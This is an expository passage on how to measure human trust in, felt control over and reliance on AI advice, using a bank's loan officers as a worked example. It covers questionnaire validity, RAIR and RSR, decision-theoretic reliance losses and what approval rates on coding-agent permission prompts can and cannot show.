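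Internal consistency was high, with an alpha of .94 for trust and .88 for distrust, and omegas of .95 and .89. Scores also differed sharply between good and bad AI. On the seven-point scale, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one. With bad AI, average distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81 for the chatbots and from 2.90 to 4.95 for the cars. Whether the AI behaved well explained 45% of the variance in trust and 41% in distrust. This known-groups test was easy to pass, because almost anyone would trust a chatbot less after it said the sky is brown. It does not show that the scale could distinguish a lending model that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 10% of the time.

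Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the seven positive items into a trust score and the five negative items, without reversing them, into a distrust score. They advise strongly against combining the two scores. They also ask users to check how the scale performs in their own data before interpreting it. If the sample is too small for that check, they ask users to share the data.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found more support for the combined total. In the first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. The total had an alpha of .94 and was between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that had performed well. It also predicted whether people intended to use the system. But when McGrath and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis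 on the same answers, they too found two factors.

The two papers' results are compatible. A total that combines trust and distrust can still show a large difference if both attitudes change, but it will mislead when they don't move in opposite directions. An officer who scores 2 on both trust and distrust gets a total of 3.7, and one who scores 6 on both gets 4.3. Both totals look roughly neutral, but the bank would want to distinguish the two officers, because the first may have no real opinion of the system yet, while the second may trust it with salaried applicants and distrust it with self-employed ones.

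Neither paper shows whether the items work the same way for good and bad systems. Scharowski and colleagues saw no substantial differences in item statistics between their four groups, so they pooled the data, but they reported no formal test of invariance. In the study by McGrath and colleagues, the total score correlated between .41 and .67 with a general tendency to trust machines when the system performed well, but only between −.09 and .15 when it performed badly. The score may mean something different in the two conditions, or a bad experience may matter more than a person's general outlook. An invariance test would help distinguish these explanations.

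### Distrust or negative wording?

All five distrust items are negative and all seven trust items are positive, so the second factor might come from the wording. Some people misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which can make those items correlate for reasons unrelated to distrust. This has happened with questionnaires on usability and website design. More recently, *Beyond Risk Reduction* used a short trust scale in a large Chinese survey and found that a positive item on competence barely correlated with a reversed item on wariness, though both were meant to measure the same facet.

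Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that many researchers already had theoretical reasons to separate distrust from trust, whereas nobody had a comparable reason to split usability in two. They also reply that trust and distrust relate differently to emotions. Positive feelings correlated .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations for each kind of feeling should be the same size with opposite signs.

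The theoretical reply makes a second factor plausible but doesn't show that these items measure it. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because some people pick high numbers whatever the question. That habit pushes all the correlations upwards, which could explain why the positive ones were stronger and the negative ones weaker. On the other hand, pooling the good and bad systems makes trust and distrust look more strongly related than they are. Their overall correlation was −.70, but the group averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −.46 among people who watched the same video.

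Researchers could help settle the matter by adding distrust items without negative content, such as "The AI is open about what it does", and trust items with negative content, such as "I would hesitate to depend on the AI". If the items still grouped by meaning, the wording objection would be much weaker. Müller and colleagues took a similar precaution with their hallucination scale, which pairs a positive and a negative statement within each dimension. Until someone does this for the scale of Jian and colleagues, the bank should report trust and distrust separately, because it can combine the scores later, but it shouldn't assume that they measure two separate attitudes.

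### Borrowed and altered scales

Researchers often change a questionnaire before using it. Scharowski and colleagues report that *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak and colleagues, 2021) estimated that more than half of publications alter the validated scales they use, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and that researchers rarely test the altered version. Vereschak and colleagues also found that only 22 of the papers they reviewed, about a quarter, defined trust.

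Changing a single word may be harmless, but nobody can know without checking, because people judge the same technology differently under different names. If the bank changes "I am confident in the system" to "I am confident in our new assistant", some officers will read the item as a question about their loyalty to the bank. A handful of cognitive interviews would be an easy way to check.

A shortened scale also needs its own validation. McGrath and colleagues cut the 12 items to three so that researchers could measure trust repeatedly during a task. In two further studies, the short version again predicted people's intentions to rely on AI recommendations. People may not act on these intentions, though, and those who have just reported that they trust a system may feel some pressure to say they would use it.

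### Three scales from 2026

Newer scales cover more specific attitudes. The table compares three of them.

| Scale | Participants | Fit (CFI) | Known-groups test | Test against behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity, Attig and colleagues | 409 in three studies | .80 to .95 in eight samples | Passed, with three game partners | None |
| Perceived predictability, Schuff and colleagues | Two studies of 200 | .997 with one factor | Passed, with five imaginary classifiers | Correlation of .05 with correct predictions |
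| Perceived value alignment, Hegemann and colleagues | 518 to explore, 259 to confirm | .969 with two factors | Passed, with two pairs of scenarios | None |

Attig and colleagues asked 94 students to play a cooperative card game with another person, an agent that followed rules derived from human play, and an agent that had learned by trial and error. As predicted, perceived cooperativity on a six-point scale was highest for the person (average 4.1), followed by the rule-based agent (3.7) and the learning agent (2.4). But the players learned whether their partner was human just before filling in the questionnaire, which may explain some of the small gap between the person and the rule-based agent. The questionnaire's 14 items fit poorly for one version of a chatbot (CFI .80), which is a reason to compare averages across systems cautiously.

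Attig and colleagues' companion scale of the sense of working as a team includes three items on the respondent's own contribution. Alpha for these items averaged only .55. Students rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the human partner, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learning agent, even though their ratings of the partner fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Attig and colleagues suggest that the items may reflect a stable, flattering view of oneself. The game also forced everyone to cooperate, which left little room for real differences. A bank that asks officers to rate their own vigilance should expect the same difficulty.

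The value alignment scale has the same wording problem. Hegemann and colleagues distinguish whether a system seems to understand what matters to its user from whether its actions reflect this. All eight items on understanding are worded positively, and all five on actions negatively. The actions factor originally had one positive item, "I can influence [this system/agent]'s decision-making process and outcomes", but its loading in the confirmatory sample was only .27 and the researchers removed it. We would expect this if the factors reflected wording, though the item was also the only one in its group about the user's influence. There is some evidence for two separate attitudes. When a self-driving car made a risky rather than careful left turn, the actions score changed by 0.81 standard deviations but the understanding score by only 0.24.

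Hegemann and colleagues removed that item and one other after looking at the confirmatory sample, then reported the fit of the remaining 13 on the same people. The CFI of .969 is therefore somewhat inflated, and the final version needs testing on a new sample. One of the 13 items, on whether the agent realised "that we had different approaches to achieving the goal", came from Attig and colleagues, who had dropped it from their own scale because it related weakly to the other items and respondents were unsure how to answer it. It has the lowest loading in Hegemann and colleagues' scale, .47.

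The predictability scale has the cleanest structure of the three, and it is the only one whose developers compared how people felt with what they could do.

### Does felt control track actual control?

Actual control requires both power and knowledge, and an overseer's knowledge must include being able to predict the system. The second study by Schuff and colleagues compared how predictable people found a system with how well they could predict it. They showed 200 people 20 decisions by a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The participants then guessed how the program would label new sentences and rated how predictable it was. The ratings correlated only .05 with the share of correct guesses, which, with 200 people, makes a true correlation above about .2 unlikely.

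The factors that changed how predictable the program seemed also differed from those that changed how well people could predict it. Heatmaps of the important words produced higher predictability ratings than bar charts with the same information, but no more correct guesses. Adding random noise to the program made people's guesses worse without lowering their ratings, though only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the study could have missed a modest drop.

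In a statistical model that also accounted for trust and several other variables, however, people who rated the program as more predictable guessed somewhat better, while people who trusted it more guessed worse. Predictability and trust ratings correlated .56, and including two overlapping ratings in one model can produce such opposite effects. The plain correlation is a better guide for a bank that has only the ratings.

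In the earlier study, which used coloured shapes and an imaginary classifier, ratings varied with how predictable the system was. Schuff and colleagues think the results differed because people have their own opinions about restaurant reviews, which can give them a false sense of understanding the program. The same could happen to loan officers, who have strong opinions about loan applications.

People can also misjudge how much control they have. *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (Alloy and Abramson, 1979) reports four experiments in which 288 students chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a green light came on. In some versions the button had no effect. Students without depression still tended to believe that they had some control if the light came on often or if they won money when it did. Depressed students judged more accurately, though later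 researchers have struggled to replicate that difference. An officer who overrules a recommendation and later sees the outcome she wanted could likewise believe that she had controlled it, even if the back office had ignored her decision.

Software can produce this effect too. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people a social media feed with settings that either worked or behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. Users often blamed themselves when the results were not what they expected. Satisfaction isn't the same as felt control, but a bank that surveys officers about a new override screen could easily get similar approval even if the screen does nothing.

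### Can a time judgement replace the rating?

Because people may flatter themselves in ratings, some psychologists prefer an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a quarter of a second later, and uses a fast-moving clock to report when each event happened. In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) found that people judged a deliberate key press to be about 15 milliseconds later than it was and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the two seemed closer together. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart. Many researchers have since used the apparent shortening of the interval as a measure of the sense of agency.

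*Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) found no significant correlation between binding and people's ratings of their own agency, though one would be expected if both measured the same feeling. Binding also did not correlate with another indirect measure, how much quieter a tone seems when people produce it themselves. The lack of correlation alone doesn't show which measure is at fault. But *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) used virtual reality to match what people saw and heard with and without action, and found equally strong binding when they had taken no action. Binding may therefore reflect the perception that one event caused another, whoever caused it. Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would measure only how much control people feel they have.

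### Self-rated and tested awareness

Aviation researchers have faced the same question about knowledge. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate their own. In its ten-item form, they rate the demands on their attention (*D*), the attention they can supply (*S*) and their understanding (*U*), and the score is

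*U* − (*D* − *S*).

None of the ten ratings has a correct answer that a researcher could check, so an operator who concentrates hard on the wrong part of the screen can score well.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) uses questions that have correct answers. The researcher freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions such as where the nearest aircraft is. For a loan officer, the questions might be how much the applicant owes and which income figure the AI used.

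Endsley, Selcon and colleagues (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of SAGAT and SART for Evaluations of Situation Awareness*, used both measures with pilots in a simulator and found that SAGAT and SART scores did not correlate. SART scores did correlate with the pilots' confidence in their own awareness. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, also found no correlation between the two measures in a military planning task. Such studies tend to be small, so they can't rule out a weak correlation, but a weak correlation would not justify using the SART rating in place of the SAGAT test.

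SAGAT's freezes interrupt the work, its questions depend partly on memory, and an officer may not need to remember a debt that she can look up in a second. But SAGAT still comes much closer than SART to showing whether she noticed the debt.

The bank can test its own felt-control questionnaire in a similar way. In a training copy of the lending software, it could give half the officers an override that works and half one that has no effect, and let all of them check the final decision. It could also hide applicants' debts from half of each group. If the officers' ratings hardly differ between the four conditions, the questionnaire may still help in studying morale, but the bank should not use it as evidence that anyone can stop a bad loan decision.

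## Scores for reliance on AI advice

Reliance is behaviour, so the bank can measure it from its officers' decisions without asking how they feel. Turning those decisions into a score is harder. Researchers use at least eight scores, and the same officer can look reckless on one and almost faultless on another.

### The two-step experiment

Most studies of appropriate reliance use the design already described, in which the officer decides alone, sees the AI's recommendation and then decides again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the officer as judge and the AI as advisor.

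The officer's first answer matters because agreement alone is weak evidence that she relied on the AI. If she already wanted to decline an application and the AI also recommends declining, its advice may have had no effect on her final decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this criticism of studies that only count how often people end up agreeing with the system.

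With both answers on record, the analyst can compute six common scores.

| Score | Count on top | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's | All decisions |
| Switch fraction | Decisions the person changed to match the AI's | Cases where the first answer differed from the AI's |
| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations that match the final decision | All wrong recommendations |
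| Under-reliance | Right recommendations that differ from the final decision | All right recommendations |
| RAIR | Wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer | Cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right |
| RSR | Right first answers kept against the AI's wrong answer | Cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong |

The last two scores, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Both exclude cases in which the person's first answer already matches the AI's. If her final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes her answer instead, it is doubtful that this should be called reliance.

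When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A loan officer who thinks an applicant can safely borrow £10,000, sees the AI recommend £20,000 and settles on £15,000 has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The score can become extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, describe a participant who first guessed 600, received advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. They excluded weights below −5 or above 5.

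### One hundred loan applications

Suppose an officer decides 100 applications, each either "approve" or "decline". Alone, she is right in 70. The AI is right in 90, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 63 cases, only the officer in 7, only the AI in 27, and neither in 3. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree whenever only one of them is right, which is in 7 + 27 = 34 cases.

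The table shows what happens under four ways of using the advice, if nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| | Never changes an answer | Always follows the AI | RAIR 0.9, RSR 0.4 | Always picks the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 90 | 90.1 | 97 |
| Agreement fraction | 66% | 100% | 94.5% | 93% |
| Switch fraction | 0% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 100% | 72% | 30% |
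| Under-reliance | 30% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| RAIR | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| RSR | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The officer in the first column ignores the AI's advice, but her over-reliance by the traditional count is still 30%, because 3 of the AI's 10 errors happen to match her own. The officer in the last column makes the best possible use of the advice and also scores 30%. RAIR and RSR distinguish the two officers.

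Neither RAIR nor RSR shows by itself whether the officer improves on the AI. In this example, the number of correct decisions is

63 + (27 × RAIR) + (7 × RSR).

A RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.4 give 63 + 24.3 + 2.8 = 90.1 correct decisions, about the same as always following the AI. The reviewer corrects 2.8 of the AI's errors but rejects its correct advice in 2.7 other cases. The bank is therefore paying for a review that barely reduces the number of errors, though it changes which applicants they affect.

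Averaging the two ratios would make the problem worse, because it can give a less accurate officer a higher score. An officer with a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 1 averages 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the officer above, but makes only 86 correct decisions. The average weights the ratios equally, although RAIR covers nearly four times as many cases as RSR.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) analyse reliance without needing to know what a person answered before seeing the AI's advice. They classify each final decision as a right or wrong acceptance of the advice, or a right or wrong override. Final accuracy exceeds the AI's accuracy exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. They warn that accuracy can rise merely because people follow a good system more often. If the officer who never changes an answer begins to accept all the advice, she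 goes from 70 correct decisions to 90 but can no longer catch any of the AI's errors.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. They selected 22 studies from 729 search results in two databases, keeping those that tested people and used at least one behavioural measure of appropriate reliance. The studies took three competing views of the concept. Ten used the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's advice and the final decision. Another ten used the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology pushed the person towards a better or a worse decision.

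The same behaviour has different labels under the different views. The last column shows the number of cases for the officer with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.4.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
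| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 2.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 24.3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 2.8 |
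| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 63 |

When an officer corrects a mistake because of the AI's advice, this counts as "correct AI reliance" on one view and "beneficial over-reliance" on another. Readers who see only "over-reliance" in a report therefore can't tell whether the advice helped or harmed the decision.

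Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the dominance scores, which are odds ratios. For automation bias, let *m* be the number of right answers a person gives up for the AI's wrong ones, *k* the number she keeps, and *N* the number of all cases. The score is

[*m* / (*N* − *m*)] / [*k* / (*N* − *k*)].

The officer in the table has *m* = 4.2 and *k* = 2.8, which gives 1.52. A score above 1 means that the AI's wrong advice changes her mind more often than not. A matching score for "detrimental algorithmic aversion" compares the 2.7 pieces of right advice she refuses with the 24.3 she accepts, and comes to 0.09. In a two-answer task, the first ratio exceeds 1 exactly when RSR is below one half, and the second exceeds 1 exactly when RAIR is below one half, so the odds ratios add little to RSR and RAIR.

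Across the 22 studies, final accuracy was the most common measure (16 studies), followed by over-reliance (13), RAIR (10), RSR (9) and under-reliance (8). About eight studies used the agreement fraction, and about eight used the switch fraction. Five measured accuracy only in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and one used the weight of advice. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these cruder measures are probably more common in the field than in this sample. The greater focus on over-reliance than under-reliance suits a safety team, but it could miss an officer who overrules all the AI's advice.

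Studies may use the same name for different formulas. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a user switches to a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance whenever a user fails to switch to a right one. By these definitions, the officer who never changes an answer would have 0% over-reliance and 100% under-reliance, while the traditional count gives 30% for both. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis divides by all initial disagreements, which gives the same officer 0% over-reliance and 79% under-reliance. For the officer with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.4, over-reliance is 72% by the traditional formula and 12% by the appendix's. The appendix also inverts the fraction for weight of advice, so an analyst who copied it would give the highest scores to the people who moved least toward the advice.

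When a task has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can give different wrong answers, and researchers must decide whether to count these cases. They could arise in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), where lay people chose between a cold, influenza and dengue. That study uses the formulas of Schemmer and colleagues, which leave such cases out. Bo and colleagues include them, and count a person who keeps her own wrong answer instead of adopting the AI's as correctly relying on herself. They reason that the advice would not have helped her, but including these cases makes their RSR a different quantity from the original.

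### When the scores disagree in practice

Bo and colleagues ran one of the more useful comparisons because they computed several scores on the same answers. In their study, 400 people answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. The advice was right and wrong equally often. Some participants saw plain advice, while others saw advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer left for them to work out. The last column below is RAIR divided by (1 − RSR), which is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

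| Advice | RAIR | RSR | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

A designer's choice of version would depend on the score used. Highlighting and the implicit answer were the only versions with clearly significant improvements in RSR, while only the disclaimer was significantly better than plain advice on the combined ratio. No version differed significantly from plain advice in final accuracy.

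The combined ratio also has a weakness, because it can be high for people who hardly use the AI at all. Suppose an officer follows 10% of the good advice she disagrees with and 2% of the bad. Her ratio is 5, far above anything in the table, but in the 100-case example she would get only about 73 decisions right.

The same participants also estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, and the result depended on how far they had to move toward the advice to count as relying on it. Reliance appeared in 79.7% of trials when moving more than 1% of the distance counted, and in 32.7% when only moving more than 99% did. The implicit answer had a slightly higher combined ratio than plain advice at the 1% threshold (1.18 against 1.07) and a lower one at the 99% threshold (1.03 against 1.45). Neither difference was significant, but a researcher who could set the threshold after seeing the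 results could choose which version looked better.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The group with the most information also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations for all three verdicts. "Appropriate reliance", which the researchers defined as the share of correct final decisions, was higher in the second group (66.9%) than in the first (61.8%), but both scores were below the AI's own accuracy.

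People in the better-informed group followed right advice more often than the other group (77.4% of cases compared with 67.8%), but they also overruled wrong advice less often (35.4% compared with 43.8%). The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice was similar in both groups, at about 13 percentage points in the better-informed group and 12 in the other. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the extra information made people agree with the AI more without helping them recognise its errors. It is less certain that people overruled wrong advice less often than that they followed right advice more often, because only a quarter of the cases had wrong advice. Both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice.

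### The right amount of reliance on the wrong cases

The used-car result involves two questions that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate: how often people should follow the AI, and in which cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the definition for this reason in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. A person may misjudge the AI's overall accuracy, or she may know its accuracy but be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Counting the errors she accepts does not show which problem she has.

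It can also lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose an officer follows the AI in 26 of the 34 disagreements, 21 times when it is right and 5 times when it is wrong. She makes 63 + 21 + 2 = 86 correct decisions, more than her own 70 but fewer than the AI's 90, which suggests that she should have followed it more. But her over-reliance is 80% and her under-reliance only 7%, which suggests that she should have followed it less.

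Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, noted that the literature does not define appropriate reliance well. They distinguished reliance graded by outcome, where following a recommendation is a mistake if the recommendation turns out to be wrong, from reliance graded by strategy, where following it is a mistake only if the person had reason to expect their own judgement to be better. Guo and colleagues later defined strategy-graded reliance mathematically.

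Their **reliance level** is the probability that the person's final decision matches the AI's, given that her own answer differed. In the example it is 26/34, or 76%, which equals the switch fraction because the task has only two answers. The important step is comparing this level with the right one.

To find that level, they imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case. The **rational baseline** is what she would earn if she had to choose the same one for every case, which here means choosing the AI and earning 90. The **rational benchmark** is what she would earn if she could look at each case and both answers before choosing.

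If nothing in a case indicates whether she or the AI is right, examining it does not help. The AI is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, so the ideal decision-maker always follows it, and the benchmark is also 90. Her RSR is then 0, but this is not a reason to mark her down, because she could only guess which cases the AI got wrong.

Now suppose the AI is weak on self-employed applicants, and the 34 disagreements divide as follows.

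| Applicant | AI right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 25 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 2 | 6 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on all 26 salaried applicants and the officer on all 8 self-employed ones. She gets 63 + 25 + 6 = 94 decisions right, which is the benchmark, so collaboration can add at most 4 correct decisions to the baseline. The appropriate reliance level is 26/34. Her scores are still imperfect, with a RAIR of 0.93, an RSR of 0.86 and a traditional over-reliance of 40%, because employment status doesn't identify every error.

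The officer with 86 correct decisions therefore follows the AI exactly as often as she should, but not in the right cases. To separate the two kinds of loss, Guo and colleagues compute one more quantity, the best score anyone could get while following the AI as often as this person does. Then

**reliance loss** = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline),

**discrimination loss** = (best score at her reliance level − her actual score) / (benchmark − baseline).

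A loss of 1 equals the largest gain that collaboration could have produced. The table applies this measure to three officers. The first is the officer with 86 correct decisions. The second overrules the AI on only four of the self-employed applicants and is right about three of them. The third is the earlier officer with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.4.

| Officer | Reliance level | Correct | Best at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
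|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 86 | 94 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 88% | 92 | 92 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RAIR 0.9, RSR 0.4 | 84% | 90.1 | 92.8 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

These officers need different help. The first has to learn which applications the AI handles badly, and telling her to trust it more or to trust it less would be useless. The second already knows which applications those are but accepts the AI's advice on them too often.

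Measuring loss in cases or money also keeps trivial errors from counting too much. If the officer and the AI were equally good at some type of application, it would not matter whose answer she took, so the loss would be zero at any reliance level. A score based on the distance from one ideal reliance level would still penalise her.

### Three experiments re-examined

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three well-known experiments, and each time it changed the conclusions a reader would draw.

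In 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that they did better, and accepted more recommendations, when the AI gave them more information. In the reanalysis, almost every group fell short of the rational baseline, because the AI was so much better than the participants that they should have just followed it. The benchmark was barely higher than the baseline, which means people could add almost nothing to the AI's advice, so the experiment was a weak test of whether people and AI complement each other.

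The reanalysis also compared a group that saw a heatmap of important words with one that saw the AI's overall accuracy. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the second had a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was better. This is a little puzzling, because the figure is the same for every review and can't show which recommendations are bad.

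Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose an AI about as accurate as their participants. On law school admission questions, people with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. They suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. According to the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A designer who accepted the original interpretation might try to lower people's trust in the AI, while the reanalysis suggests telling them where it tends to fail.

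In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

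That result also matters for every score that requires a first answer. If answering first changes how much people rely on the AI, the two-step experiment alters the behaviour it is meant to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may also stick to their first answer, and that many real decisions don't involve one. A bank whose officers normally see the recommendation along with the file can't assume that a reliance level measured in the two-step experiment applies to their everyday work.

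### What the framework needs

To compute these losses, the bank would first need a payoff for every outcome. The example treats all errors as equal, but a bad loan may cost the bank far more than a wrongly refused one, and the refused applicant would weigh the two errors differently. Changing the payoffs can change the appropriate level of reliance, so someone has to choose them and justify the choice.

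The bank would also need the officer's own answer, or a substitute. Under the framework, one person can supply the human answer and another can make the final decision, so the bank could use answers from officers who work without the AI. Using their answers would avoid influencing the officer under test, but it would not show what she would have decided.

The benchmark is the hardest part to estimate. Employment status has two values, but a real loan file may be unlike any other in the data. If the analyst treats every file as its own category, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows each answer in advance. In the example, the benchmark would rise from 94 to 97, and the officers would be blamed for three errors that nothing in the file could have helped them avoid. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound and use it for their main results. They also group similar cases to get a lower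 bound, and report that their conclusions hold with both. A bank should publish both figures, because the upper bound includes the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove.

Even with a good benchmark, a high discrimination loss may mean that the officer misjudges the AI or that she misjudges herself, and the method does not show which. It also assumes that she chooses either her own answer or the AI's, so it does not cover an officer who settles on a loan of £15,000 between the two. Guo and colleagues also admit that training aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

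### Why RAIR and RSR are still worth reporting

Schemmer and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They accept that if an AI's errors are random, so that nobody can detect them, people should follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is better on average. They intend their ratios for tasks where a substantial share of the errors follow a pattern that a person could learn. The ratios are therefore easiest to defend when the bank has shown that such a pattern exists, as one does for the self-employed applicants.

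Unlike the losses, RAIR and RSR distinguish between cases where the AI talked someone out of a right decision and cases where she would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues argue that this difference matters ethically. The officer with an RSR of 0.4 gives up 4.2 right decisions per 100 applications. The ideal decision-maker also gives up one right decision, but has no loss. An auditor who handles complaints would want to know about these lost decisions, even if following the AI was a sensible policy in most of those cases.

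The two ratios can be calculated without payoffs or a model of an ideal decision-maker, and together they can reveal differences that a single accuracy figure would not show. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues with 200 people, as summarised by Casolin and colleagues, explanations that showed which features mattered raised RAIR but did not significantly change RSR. The explanations helped people accept good advice, but there was no sign that they helped people resist bad advice.

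Together, the ratios give a rough measure of discrimination. In cases where either the person or the AI is right, but not both, RAIR + RSR − 1 is the rate at which the person follows the AI when it is right minus the rate when it is wrong. It is 0 for someone who always follows the AI, never follows it or tosses a coin. The first officer in the last table scores 0.06, and the second scores 0.39. The measure still relies on hindsight, so a value below 1 does not prove that the person could have done better.

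The bank should also publish the counts behind the ratios, partly because a single decision changes an RSR based on seven cases by 14 percentage points. For each officer, it should give the number of cases in each of the eight rows above, split by type of applicant. Readers can then recompute every score for yes-or-no decisions in this comparison, using whichever formula they prefer. They can also see whether an officer's low RSR comes from salaried applicants, where overruling the AI would rarely have helped, or from self-employed ones, where it usually would have.

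## Approval rates, override rates and planted-error tests

RAIR, RSR and the loss measures all need cases with a known right answer. The bank's everyday logs lack those answers, but the bank can calculate an override rate from them without collecting more data. Software companies have the same kind of figure for coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and ask a person's permission before running a command.

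### Why a count is not enough

Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 requests from an AI system and ought to refuse 100 of them.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Sound requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 1 in 100 at random | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| Catches every bad request but is overcautious | 100 | 200 | 97% |
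| Refuses 3 in 100 at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who approves everything are a single percentage point apart, and the perfect reviewer has the same approval rate as someone refusing at random. If *p* is the share of bad requests, then

refusal rate = *p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false-refusal rate.

The left-hand side comes from the log, but all three quantities on the right are unknown. When *p* is small, the catch rate hardly affects the total.

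Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure is consistent with both of the 97% reviewers in the table. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can clearly refuse. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and nobody knows how many of the commands should have been refused. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate. The rise could mean that users have become less attentive, that the agent proposes fewer bad commands, or that it now asks about different things.

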